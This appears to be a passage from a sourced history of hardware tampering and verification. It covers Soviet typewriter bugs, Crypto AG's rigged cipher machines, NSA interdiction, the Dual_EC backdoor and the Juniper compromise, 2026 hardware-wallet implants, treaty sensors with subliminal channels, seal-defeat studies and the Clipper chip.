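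But the method was slow. According to Maneki, the searchers used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film and had trouble getting more. Engineers learned which parts to examine by taking apart a bugged typewriter and a clean one side by side. They then trained staff from other agencies to check typewriters in the field, and those inspections found the ten remaining implants.

### Seals, staples and fish bait

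The NSA also had to guard against the Soviets bugging the replacements. Before shipping, NSA staff tested and X-rayed each item and took it apart to record anything unusual. They kept the results in a library so that they could compare the equipment with its earlier state when it came back for periodic examination. Staff then carried out "special procedures" in another trailer. The NSA has not explained these procedures, and the released copy of the classified version of its history, *Learning from the Enemy*, has a blank at that point.

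Most of the other precautions were meant to reveal tampering. Staff coated components with a material that would show any interference, and sealed the equipment in plastic bags they believed nobody in the Soviet Union could reproduce. They packed the boxes in crates and wrapped the crates in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo, exempt from Soviet customs inspection. The staples in the burlap and the seals on the straps had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded the date whenever someone opened a door. Couriers went with the shipment, guards watched it in Germany, and alarms protected it overnight in the embassy attic.

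As far as the NSA could tell, nobody tampered with any of it. The Soviets may not have tried, or they could have tampered without leaving a trace, although with so many different measures in place, they would have had to defeat several at once.

These measures also depend on people using them properly. In spring 1984 an NSA chemist visited the USS Mount Whitney, a Navy ship, to see how it stored the secret keys for its cipher machines. The keys came in a protective canister inside a special plastic bag. The canister was designed so that the user would take out only that day's key, but the man in charge of the keys had emptied it all at once, which removed the protection. He praised the bags as great for storing fish bait. The chemist blamed the NSA, which had been sending out such products without teaching anyone how to use them.

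After GUNMAN, the NSA expanded its anti-tamper work. Its technicians developed holographic and prism labels that an adversary couldn't easily copy after removing them from a package. In 1989 the agency combined its anti-tamper programmes in a single division, with a separate branch to train users. The State Department opened a facility in 1988 to inspect and package office equipment before sending it abroad. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that by then the department was trying to protect typewriters and other equipment during purchase, storage, transport, installation and repair.

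### The new embassy building

The Americans were also building a new embassy in Moscow at the time, and it proved a much worse security failure than the typewriters. In 1966 the NSA had urged the use of American materials and workers, and warned that the only way to find some Soviet implants was to destroy much of the structure around them. The State Department didn't take the advice. Construction began in 1979, and Soviet factories cast the concrete sections off site with no American supervision. On site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers. At the new Soviet embassy in Washington, about 30 Soviet supervisors watched 100 Americans, and the concrete was poured on site.

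American agencies had thought they could neutralise any devices they found. By 1985, when the United States stopped the work, inspectors had found surveillance equipment throughout the structure. The Senate committee called this the most massive and skilful bugging operation in history and recommended demolishing the building.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes how Soviet workers had also mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the building's concrete. These produced so many false signals that a detector was of little use. Soviet engineers had hidden the typewriter bugs differently, by suppressing the harmonics that would set off an American detector. The inspectors also had no clean copy of the building to compare it with.

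In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system and a case of the devices. Strauss thought the gesture was sincere, but replied that if he tried to use the building, people would assume the KGB had disclosed three quarters of the devices and kept quiet about the rest. The Americans eventually replaced the top floors with new ones for sensitive work, using American materials and a largely American workforce. The embassy opened in 2000, with public functions on the old floors below.

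## Tampering by the supplier and in transit, 1970 to 2026

Soviet intelligence had to get hold of the embassy's typewriters somewhere between the factory and Moscow. A service that controls the factory can skip that step because the customer buys the altered machine. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, sold altered machines this way for more than two decades through the Swiss company Crypto AG.

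### Crypto AG

During the Cold War, many governments that couldn't design their own cipher machines bought them from Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by Boris Hagelin. Switzerland's neutrality was part of the company's appeal. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought Crypto AG for $5.75 million. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* Gizmodo puts the number at 62 or more, including Japan, Egypt, Iran and Italy, and notes that the Soviet Union and China never bought any. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), the Washington Post investigation that exposed the operation, reports that the company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest.

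Anyone who opened a rigged machine would have found no extra part, because there wasn't one. The weakness was in the algorithm, the procedure that the machine used to scramble a message. A cipher machine of this kind generates a long stream of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message:

cᵢ = pᵢ ⊕ kᵢ

Here pᵢ is a bit of the message, kᵢ is a bit of the keystream, and cᵢ is the bit that the machine transmits. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. As long as the keystream is random and never repeats, an eavesdropper learns nothing from c. But suppose that it starts again after T bits. Then

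cᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₊ₜ = pᵢ ⊕ pᵢ₊ₜ

The keystream cancels out, leaving the eavesdropper with two stretches of ordinary language mixed together. Codebreakers can usually separate them by guessing likely words.

In the 1960s, the NSA analyst Peter Jenks realized that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Miller reports that the NSA then designed all the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto AG released in 1967, three years before the company was sold.

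A designer can also weaken a machine by limiting how many different keystreams it can produce. Suppose a machine accepts a 100-bit key but can produce only 2⁴⁰ keystreams. An eavesdropper who knows the design has about 1.1 trillion possibilities to try, which takes 13 days at a million a second. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ keys at that speed would take about 40,000 trillion years.

Customers tested their machines, but a weak keystream can pass all the usual statistical tests, which check whether each character appears about as often as it should and whether there are obvious patterns. According to Miller, the agencies wanted flaws that such tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. Comparing the machine with a known-good copy, the method that exposed the Selectric implants, wouldn't have worked either, because every machine of the same version had the same flaw.

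The company's own engineers were best placed to notice the tampering, though most of them didn't know who owned the company. Miller reports that two of them, Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli, studied a model called the HC-570 and became convinced that they could break its cipher by comparing 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. Caflisch later designed a much stronger algorithm, and the factory built 50 machines with it before managers stopped production. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the machines of Syrian customers who had complained. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and the company fired Frutiger.

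Crypto could also reassure suspicious customers. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who was in on the secret, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old voice scrambler and told the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from Crypto.

Daily Sabah (2020), citing the CIA's internal history of the operation, reports that the machines supplied roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. According to the same history, customers were paying to have their secrets read by at least two foreign countries, "and possibly as many as five or six". Bart Jacobs, a Dutch computer scientist, reported in 2020 that Dutch codebreakers had helped the British read Argentina's machines during the Falklands War. Anyone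 who learns how a weak algorithm works can exploit it, and the CIA and the BND couldn't keep that knowledge to themselves.

The Washington Post and the public broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland conducted the 2020 investigation jointly. They drew on leaked copies of the CIA history and a BND one, and on interviews with former employees. The CIA declined to comment. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the Swiss authorities opened an investigation on the day the story appeared. That November, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's secret services concluded that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines. Swiss intelligence had also benefited from this, while the ministers who were supposed to supervise it mostly did not know until 2019. The evidence is strong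 because leaked histories from both owners agree, participants have confirmed much of their content, and an official inquiry with access to secret files supports the central claim.

### Farewell and the Siberian pipeline

The Soviet agents who bought or stole Western technology in the early 1980s were breaking export controls, so unlike Crypto AG's customers, they could not complain to the manufacturer when the technology failed.

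In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began handing over about 4,000 documents on the KGB's efforts to acquire Western technology. The documents showed what the Soviets already had and what they still wanted, and France shared them with the United States. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, of the National Security Council staff, suggested to the director of the CIA that the United States let the Soviets acquire some of the items they wanted, with faults built in.

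Weiss described the results in a 1996 article in the CIA's journal. He wrote that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, but he didn't mention an explosion.

The story of the pipeline explosion comes from *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who had also served on the National Security Council staff. Reed wrote that the CIA had arranged for the Soviets to obtain pipeline control software with hidden code, which let it run normally for a while and then changed the pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure broke the joints and welds. By his account, the blast was equal to three kilotons of TNT and was the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Most retellings place it in June 1982.

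The size of the explosion alone doesn't rule the story out. Three kilotons is about the energy in 350,000 cubic metres of natural gas, which is roughly what three kilometres of a large high-pressure pipeline holds. Soviet pipelines also exploded by accident. In 1989 gas leaking from one near Ufa ignited as two trains passed, and more than 500 people died.

The timing is harder to believe. If Weiss made his suggestion in January, the CIA had about five months to get the software written and delivered to the Soviets, who then had to install it and run it long enough to trust it. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the Tyumen region of Siberia, told the *Moscow Times* in 2004 that the only pipeline explosion there in 1982 happened in April. He blamed poor construction and said that nobody died and workers soon repaired the damage. Pchelintsev had reason to deny an American success,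 but Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, also found no press report from 1982 and no declassified document that confirmed Reed's version. Other critics doubt that Soviet pipelines of the time relied on software that could have caused such an accident.

Weiss had died in 2003, and nobody has produced the code, a satellite record or a second witness with direct knowledge. The supply of flawed technology probably happened in some form, since a participant described it in an account that the CIA chose to publish. The explosion rests on one man's memoir, more than twenty years later, and histories of cyberwarfare should not present it as established fact, as they often do.

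### Parcels opened on the way

The clearest published description of interdiction is in a June 2010 article that an NSA manager wrote for colleagues in an internal newsletter. The article was among the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took from the agency, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014.

According to the manager, the NSA intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to its targets and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff from its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the internet. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. One of the article's two photographs shows staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American manufacturer. The other shows the workstation where they loaded the implant.

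The article also gave the example of the Syrian case mentioned earlier, in which a beacon first called back several months after delivery. The NSA knew that the equipment would go into the Syrian telephone company's internet backbone, but not that the country's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. The one parcel therefore also gave the agency access to the mobile network, which it had never managed to enter.

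In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue, dating from around 2008, of about 50 NSA tools. Some were firmware for particular servers, hard drives and firewalls, and would survive if the owner reinstalled the operating system. Others were physical parts, including a USB plug with a radio inside that cost about $20,000 each in batches of 50. Another part cost $30, fitted inside a monitor cable and had no transmitter. An operator aimed a radar beam at it and reconstructed the screen's image from the reflection, using the same principle as the Thing.

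The newsletter is better evidence than the catalogue because it describes operations that took place. But it is a leaked document, written by someone who had good reason to present the programme as a success, and nobody outside the NSA has publicly shown a router with one of these implants. That may be because the implants are hard to find. Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said in 2015 that the company had looked for implants and found none, but didn't know what they would look like.

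Within days of Greenwald's publication, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to ask for new rules on surveillance, and warned that such operations would destroy trust in American technology. Stewart said that Cisco would ship equipment for its most worried customers to an address with no connection to the buyer, so that an eavesdropper wouldn't know which parcel to open. Some customers collected their equipment from the distributor in person. Neither measure helps if the agency learns the real destination some other way, and Stewart admitted that Cisco couldn't guarantee anything.

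### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

A flaw in a published standard can affect everyone who follows it, while an implant in a parcel affects only one customer. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC for short), a random number generator that many cryptographers now believe the NSA had designed to be predictable.

Computers use random numbers to choose secret encryption keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the traffic without breaking the cipher. The US government openly proposed built-in access for the police with its Clipper chip in 1993, but if the random number generator Dual_EC had a backdoor, nobody told its users.

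The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together to give other points on it. It keeps a secret number s, called its state. At each step it calculates

sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP) and rᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢ₊₁Q)

where sP means P added to itself s times, and x( ) takes the first coordinate of a point. The new state stays secret. The generator outputs r, minus its first 16 bits. Working back from sQ to s is practically impossible, so the output should reveal nothing about the state.

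But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output and tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. One of them gives the right point, sᵢ₊₁Q. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sᵢ₊₁Q) = sᵢ₊₁(dQ) = sᵢ₊₁P

The first coordinate of that point is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper uses a little more output to identify the right candidate, and can then calculate every number the generator will produce.

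Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They were careful not to accuse anyone, since neither they nor anybody else could tell whether somebody knew d. The NSA supplied the points in the standard and never showed how it had picked them, although there are well-known ways to generate such constants so that others can check that nothing is hidden in them.

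In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards and had steered Dual_EC through standardization. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products.

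The case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, shows the trouble with defending such a weakness on the grounds that only the holder of d can use it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the firmware of its NetScreen firewalls. One piece let anyone who knew a particular password log in as an administrator. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic that the firewalls carried between offices over encrypted connections (VPNs).

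Stephen Checkoway and other academic cryptographers reconstructed the second one by comparing old versions of the firmware. Juniper had added Dual_EC in 2008, using its own Q instead of the standard's. In principle this was harmless, because ScreenOS passed the output through a second, older generator that would have hidden it. But the two routines shared a counter, which the Dual_EC routine left at its final value. As a result, the loop for the second generator never ran, and the raw Dual_EC output went straight to the rest of the system. The same release lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32, which was enough for an attack on Dual_EC, since that needs about 30.

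In 2012 someone got into Juniper's code and replaced Q with a different value. The intruder had to change almost nothing else apart from matching test data. Whoever chose the new Q presumably knew the matching d, and so could record VPN traffic anywhere along its route and decrypt it. The firewalls kept working normally, and Juniper itself distributed the altered firmware to customers for three years. To confirm that the attack was practical, Checkoway's group put their own Q into the firmware and decrypted a VPN connection.

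The intruder only had to change one constant, Q, in the existing Dual_EC mechanism, and didn't need to steal the NSA's secret number. An inspector who compared the two versions would have seen one string of random-looking digits in place of another. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q, and the company didn't say it would remove Dual_EC altogether until 2016.

The evidence for the change is strong because anyone can examine the firmware. The evidence about who was involved is much weaker. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a foreign government had been responsible, but did not name it. Citing unnamed people and an internal document, Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the company's investigators had blamed a hacking group linked to China, and that Juniper had originally added Dual_EC because the US Defense Department, a large customer, wanted it. Nobody has shown that the NSA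 knew the d for Juniper's first Q, so the intruder may have taken over a mechanism that no one had yet been using. With that reservation, the Juniper case is the main historical evidence that hidden access built for one party can end up serving another.

### The hardware wallets of 2026

Criminals could also profit from altered equipment. On 9 October 2026, thieves emptied hundreds of cryptocurrency accounts whose owners had kept their keys in hardware wallets, devices meant to protect keys from hackers. Bitquery, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about 315 accounts and losses of about $102 million, an average of some $324,000 per account (Zetter, 2026, *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*). Other estimates start at $86 million. Ledger, the French company that made the wallets, hasn't confirmed a total.

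When an owner sets up one of these wallets, its screen shows a 24-word recovery phrase to write down and keep in case the device breaks. Anyone who has the phrase can spend the money without the device. A secure chip protects the keys, but the phrase has to pass from that chip to the screen in readable form, and the thieves collected it there.

Ledger's security team described the implant on 13 October. Martin (2026) reports in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* that it reads data on its way to the screen, detects the recovery phrase during setup and sends it out over the mobile phone network. The implant leaves the wallet's firmware and secure chip unchanged. The Soviets also took this approach with the Selectrics.

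It also explains why Ledger's authenticity check did not help. The check is a form of attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key inside it to sign a statement of its identity and the software it runs. The statement was true because the chip was genuine, but the chip could not detect another circuit board beside it. *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one victim's wallet arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the check.

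The confirmed thefts all involved wallets from CryptoBilis, a Malaysian shop that Ledger had authorised to sell its products. Earlier in the year, the security researcher Joe Grand had found cruder implants in Ledger wallets, and he told the company in March. Those wallets came from unauthorised online sellers that soon disappeared. *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand, 2026) gives a Reddit complaint from August 2025 as the first contact with the case. That complaint had already warned of wallets sold to steal their buyers' money. By the summer of 2026, the standard advice to buy only from the maker or an authorised seller no longer protected people.

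Ledger's Czech competitor Trezor had also supplied CryptoBilis. On 28 October a customer in Indonesia told Trezor that he had opened his Safe 5 wallet and found an extra circuit board with a cellular module and an antenna between the main board and the screen. Trezor interviewed him by video and published a warning two days later, before it had received the device. "We'd rather warn people now than wait for confirmation," Trezor executive Danny Sanders told The Block (*Trezor reports suspected hardware implant in Safe 5 sold by CryptoBilis*, 2026).

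The report turned out to be right. Trezor later examined 48 wallets from CryptoBilis customers and found implants in three, all Safe 5s, according to *Čip pro krádež kryptoměn byl propašován i do českých peněženek* (2026) on the Czech site Lupa.cz. That is about 6%, though customers who send in a wallet for inspection aren't a random sample. No Trezor owner has reported a theft.

Trezor found a way to disable the implants with a software update. According to a spokesperson cited in Protos' *Trezor cuts reseller network by 80% after finding more spy implants*, the implant starts recording when it detects a specific sequence of commands to the display. On 11 November Trezor changed the order of the commands so that the implant never starts recording, without changing what appears on the screen. The update can't protect a phrase that the implant has already sent, and the attackers could presumably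 program their next implants to recognise the new order.

Owners can do little to check their wallets themselves. The Indonesian customer had noticed that his wallet's weight was off, but Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026) reports that Trezor advises against weighing or opening a wallet, because small differences can have innocent causes. Ledger, however, lets owners open its wallets and publishes instructions.

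It is still uncertain where the implants were installed. A German customer known as Johannes found them in two Ledger wallets from different branches of MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain. He concluded that someone had compromised Ledger's own supply chain, partly because a shop employee told him that the wallets were new and that returned ones go back to Ledger. Ledger suggested instead that shops had bought from illegitimate sources or resold returned wallets. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation. The explanation fits the lack of any confirmed case, as of 30 November, involving a wallet from Ledger's own online shop, but Ledger is the source for that too. By then it had acknowledged altered devices outside Southeast Asia and was investigating in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

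Both makers have tightened their rules for resellers. Trezor dropped about 80% of its resellers, most of them for failing to meet new requirements on where they get devices, how they store them and who can touch them. Ledger's chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, said the company was reviewing its controls on direct sales and resellers, in a statement carried by Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack, Ledger to review*.

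The evidence that the implants exist is in the top grade because both manufacturers and at least one independent researcher have recovered and examined them, unlike the chips in the Supermicro story. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind them. Protos reports that Ledger's investigation pointed to an organised crime group that spent millions on logistics, servers to collect the phrases and ways to launder the money. Trezor says it doesn't know who was responsible, and EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reported on 5 December that the culprits remained unidentified. Neither company has named a state as a suspect.

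## Treaty sensors, seals and the Clipper chip: hardware as an enforcer from 1978

The cases so far involved tampering by outsiders. In the 1970s, long before anyone proposed location checks for AI chips, arms-control engineers had to deal with tampering by whoever held the device, because a treaty sensor has to sit in the country it monitors.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, call treaty monitoring a "backwards security problem". A bank owns the building it guards, and a thief usually has little money and few helpers. In treaty monitoring, the suspect is a state that has national laboratories, owns the monitored building and keeps the inspectors out much of the time.

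### A sensor that neither side trusts

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Each sensor would be buried near a test site to record tremors, and the host country would handle its data. The inspector would need to know that the host hadn't altered the readings, and the host would need to know that the sensor sent nothing else, since a foreign device near a military site would be a good place to hide an implant.

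Ordinary encryption can't let the host read the sensor's data and also stop the host from forging it. If the sensor encrypts the data with a secret key, the host can't read it, and if the sensor sends it unencrypted, the host can replace it.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a way out that uses a cipher with two keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. Only the sensor has the encryption key, while the inspector and the host both have the decryption key. Each message also contains something that the inspector expects to see. In Simmons's example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. The host decrypts the message before passing it on, and finds a reading and 16 zeros. If the host invents a message instead, it will decrypt to 64 random-looking bits, and the chance that the last 16 are all zeros is

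2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴ = 1/2¹⁶ = 1/65,536

A cipher with a single key works less well, because a host who had the key in advance could forge readings. The inspector therefore has to withhold the key until the message has arrived, so the host can't find out what the sensor sent until afterwards.

The sensor also needs physical protection. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook on security engineering, describes a design in which engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. Anyone trying to dig out the tube would shake the seismometers, which would record the attempt. The sensor added a digital signature to its data, a number that only someone with a secret key can calculate but that anyone can check. Neither side could know the key, because a country could then disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that an official who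 knew the key had defected and forged the reading. So the sensor had to generate the key itself, after both sides had sealed the device.

### Ten bits and a thousand silos

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to hide 100 Minuteman nuclear missiles among 1,000 silos (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). Trucks would keep driving between the silos, sometimes with a missile and sometimes without, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. But the Soviet Union also had to be able to check that there were no more than 100 missiles.

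The proposed solution was to put a sealed unit in each silo, containing a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. Each unit would send one bit, for "missile" or "no missile", with a signature the Americans couldn't forge. The Soviets would query every silo and count the missiles without learning where they were.

This was safe only if a unit could send nothing more. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten extra bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), all the experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons saw that the signatures could carry extra information.

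His simplest example uses a cipher that secretly has two encryption keys. A message decrypts to the same text whichever key the sensor used, so the host reads what it expects and can't tell that the message carries anything else. But an accomplice who knows both keys can encrypt the text with each and see which result matches the message. If the first key means 0 and the second means 1, the sensor has sent one hidden bit. Simmons called this hidden capacity a subliminal channel and showed that detecting one can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

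Some signature schemes have room for far more than one bit. In a scheme devised by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, a large prime number p and a base ω are public, and the signer has a secret number u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r and calculates

x = ωʳ mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The signer then finds the y for which

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

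The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it, but someone who knows u can also rearrange the second equation to recover r:

r = (m − ux)/y mod (p − 1)

Nobody checking the signature can tell whether r was random. A rigged sensor can use a hidden message as r, and an accomplice who knows u can read the message.

Suppose p = 23, ω = 5, u = 7, the visible message is 13 and the hidden message is 3. Then x = 5³ mod 23 = 10, and the second equation becomes 13 = 70 + 3y mod 22, which y = 3 satisfies. The accomplice recovers the hidden message by calculating (13 − 70)/3 = −19, which equals 3 mod 22. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long. By Simmons's count, a third of the bits in a signed message of this kind carry the visible message, a third authenticate it, and a third are free for hidden use.

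Generating u inside the sealed unit would stop this method, because the accomplice wouldn't know u. But the textbook describes another method that doesn't require the accomplice to know u. The sensor's designer and the accomplice agree on ten bits of x that will carry the hidden message. The sensor then tries random values of r until those bits match the message, which takes 1,024 attempts on average.

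The remedy is a signature scheme that involves no random choice, such as the standard form of RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the sensor cannot hide information in the signature. The host would also have to control when the messages leave, because a deliberate delay can carry information too.

It isn't clear how dangerous the flaw was in 1978. Simmons writes that the earliest subliminal channels could carry only "a couple of bits". At two bits per reply, a unit would have needed five replies to send a silo's number, and the missile might have moved by then. The NSA reportedly accepted that his method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

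The history is also less certain than the mathematics, because it rests mainly on Simmons's recollections, which he wrote about 20 years later, partly from old notes he no longer fully understood. One reader told ScienceBlogs that the SALT II arms treaty, supposedly the reason for the plan, didn't require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and that Simmons may have been thinking of the MX, a later missile. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than to the flaw he had found.

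### Building ten and opening some

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed that each party add its own proof that the data are genuine. The scheme links two or more private authentication channels, so each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A forger would need every party's cooperation, and none of the data has to be secret from anyone. He concluded that the problem of trustworthy verification finally had a complete technical solution. But the paper assumes that a working sensor exists and that all cheating involves its data. Someone still has to build the sensor, and the other side will suspect that it has hidden functions.

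Joint design helps because both sides can read the plans, but it doesn't show that the factory followed them. The textbook describes a further safeguard called cut and choose, in which one side builds several units and hands them all over before knowing which of them the other side will take apart.

Suppose there are n units, the builder has altered k of them, and the other side opens m at random. The chance that none of the opened units is an altered one is

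C(n − k, m)/C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the builder alters two units out of ten and the other side opens four, this is C(8, 4)/C(10, 4) = 70/210, or one in three. The table gives the chance of missing every altered unit in a batch of ten:

| Units opened | One altered | Two altered | Four altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 62% | 33% |
| 4 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
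| 6 | 40% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 2% | 0% |

A builder who alters many units will probably get caught, but one who alters a single unit has a fair chance of escaping detection. That unit may not be much use, though, because if the other side installs just one of the unopened units, there is a 10% chance that it will be the altered one, however many units are opened first. Opening more units does raise the chance of catching the builder, and detection might end the treaty, so the method works mainly as a deterrent.

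Large batches are harder to protect when the builder needs only a few altered units. If ten units in a batch of 1,000 have been altered, someone who opens 100 at random still has a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The formula also holds only if taking a unit apart always reveals an alteration. That is a reasonable assumption for an extra circuit board, but much less so for a small change inside a chip. Random selection guards only against tampering by the builder, and can't stop the host from altering the installed unit later.

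Sandia's more recent equipment is also designed to deal with this. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes sensors that sign and number every message, so that a missing or repeated one stands out. An enclosure destroys the signing key if it detects tampering, so the host can't sign readings of its own. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a related device, the Red Box, which lets the host review the data and black out parts of it while the inspector can still trust the rest.

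### How well seals work

Inspectors can't watch every container and sensor, so they rely heavily on seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material worldwide, verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to its *Small device big effect*. An inspector may close a container with one of these coin-sized seals and return years later to check whether anyone has opened it.

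A seal fails when someone opens and recloses it, or replaces it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent 15 years testing how easily people could do this. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 kinds of seal it tested, using tools and supplies available to almost anyone. The seals ranged from simple mechanical ones to advanced electronic ones, and their prices varied by a factor of 10,000.

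| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few seals were far harder to defeat than the rest. Expensive seals were hardly any better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. An earlier Los Alamos study, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, had defeated all 94 of its seals and also found price a poor guide to security.

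Defeating a seal in the field would be harder than these numbers suggest. The times are for one person who had already practised the attack, and learning to do it well often took much longer than devising it. The team also proved only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7% passed more informal tests. For 52%, the users agreed after a demonstration or a briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. Even so, a state has far more time and money than Johnston's team did, and about a fifth of the seals played some part in nuclear safeguards.

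The results are evidence about inspectors as much as about seals. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a test at a 2006 conference in which 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaged products, some of which a student had tampered with using simple methods. The experts did no better than chance.

The team mainly recommends better training. Inspectors should learn how attackers could defeat the particular seal they use, and practise on samples that someone has already attacked. Johnston estimates that 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often involve changing how people install and inspect a seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% have feasible countermeasures that are more difficult or expensive, and 13% have no practical one. These figures reflect the team's judgment of what inspectors could do,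 not a count of the attacks they caught after training. Many users may not bother with such checks. When the NSA issued security bags, one sailor recommended them for fish bait.

In treaty work, even a well-trained inspector may not be allowed to touch the seal. Johnston and colleagues point out that inspectors often have to watch while the host's staff put it on or take it off, which gives the staff an opportunity to cheat. Cheating is harder if inspectors can choose which seals to use and keep the used parts. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) found that manufacturers had designed few seals with disarmament in mind.

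Johnston's team thinks conventional seals have a basic flaw, because an opened seal must preserve the evidence until the next inspection, and meanwhile the intruder can hide that evidence or fit a fresh copy. The team's "anti-evidence" seals instead hold a secret that the inspector stores at installation, and they erase it if anyone opens them. An intruder who makes a perfect copy of the hardware still doesn't know what secret to put in it. Sandia's enclosure relies on the same principle when it destroys the signing key.

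One prototype, the Time Trap, used less than $8 worth of parts. When someone opens the container, it displays the time and a secret code for that minute, and it erases the codes for all later times. An inspector who finds a wrong time or code knows that someone has already opened the container. Johnston and Warner admit that such seals have their own problems, including battery life, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors. They also complain that nobody is interested in better seals.

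### The Clipper chip

The American government tried to use telephone hardware to enforce a rule. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls well enough to keep everyone out, including the police. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative with built-in access for wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to use it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The public learned of the design in April 1993.

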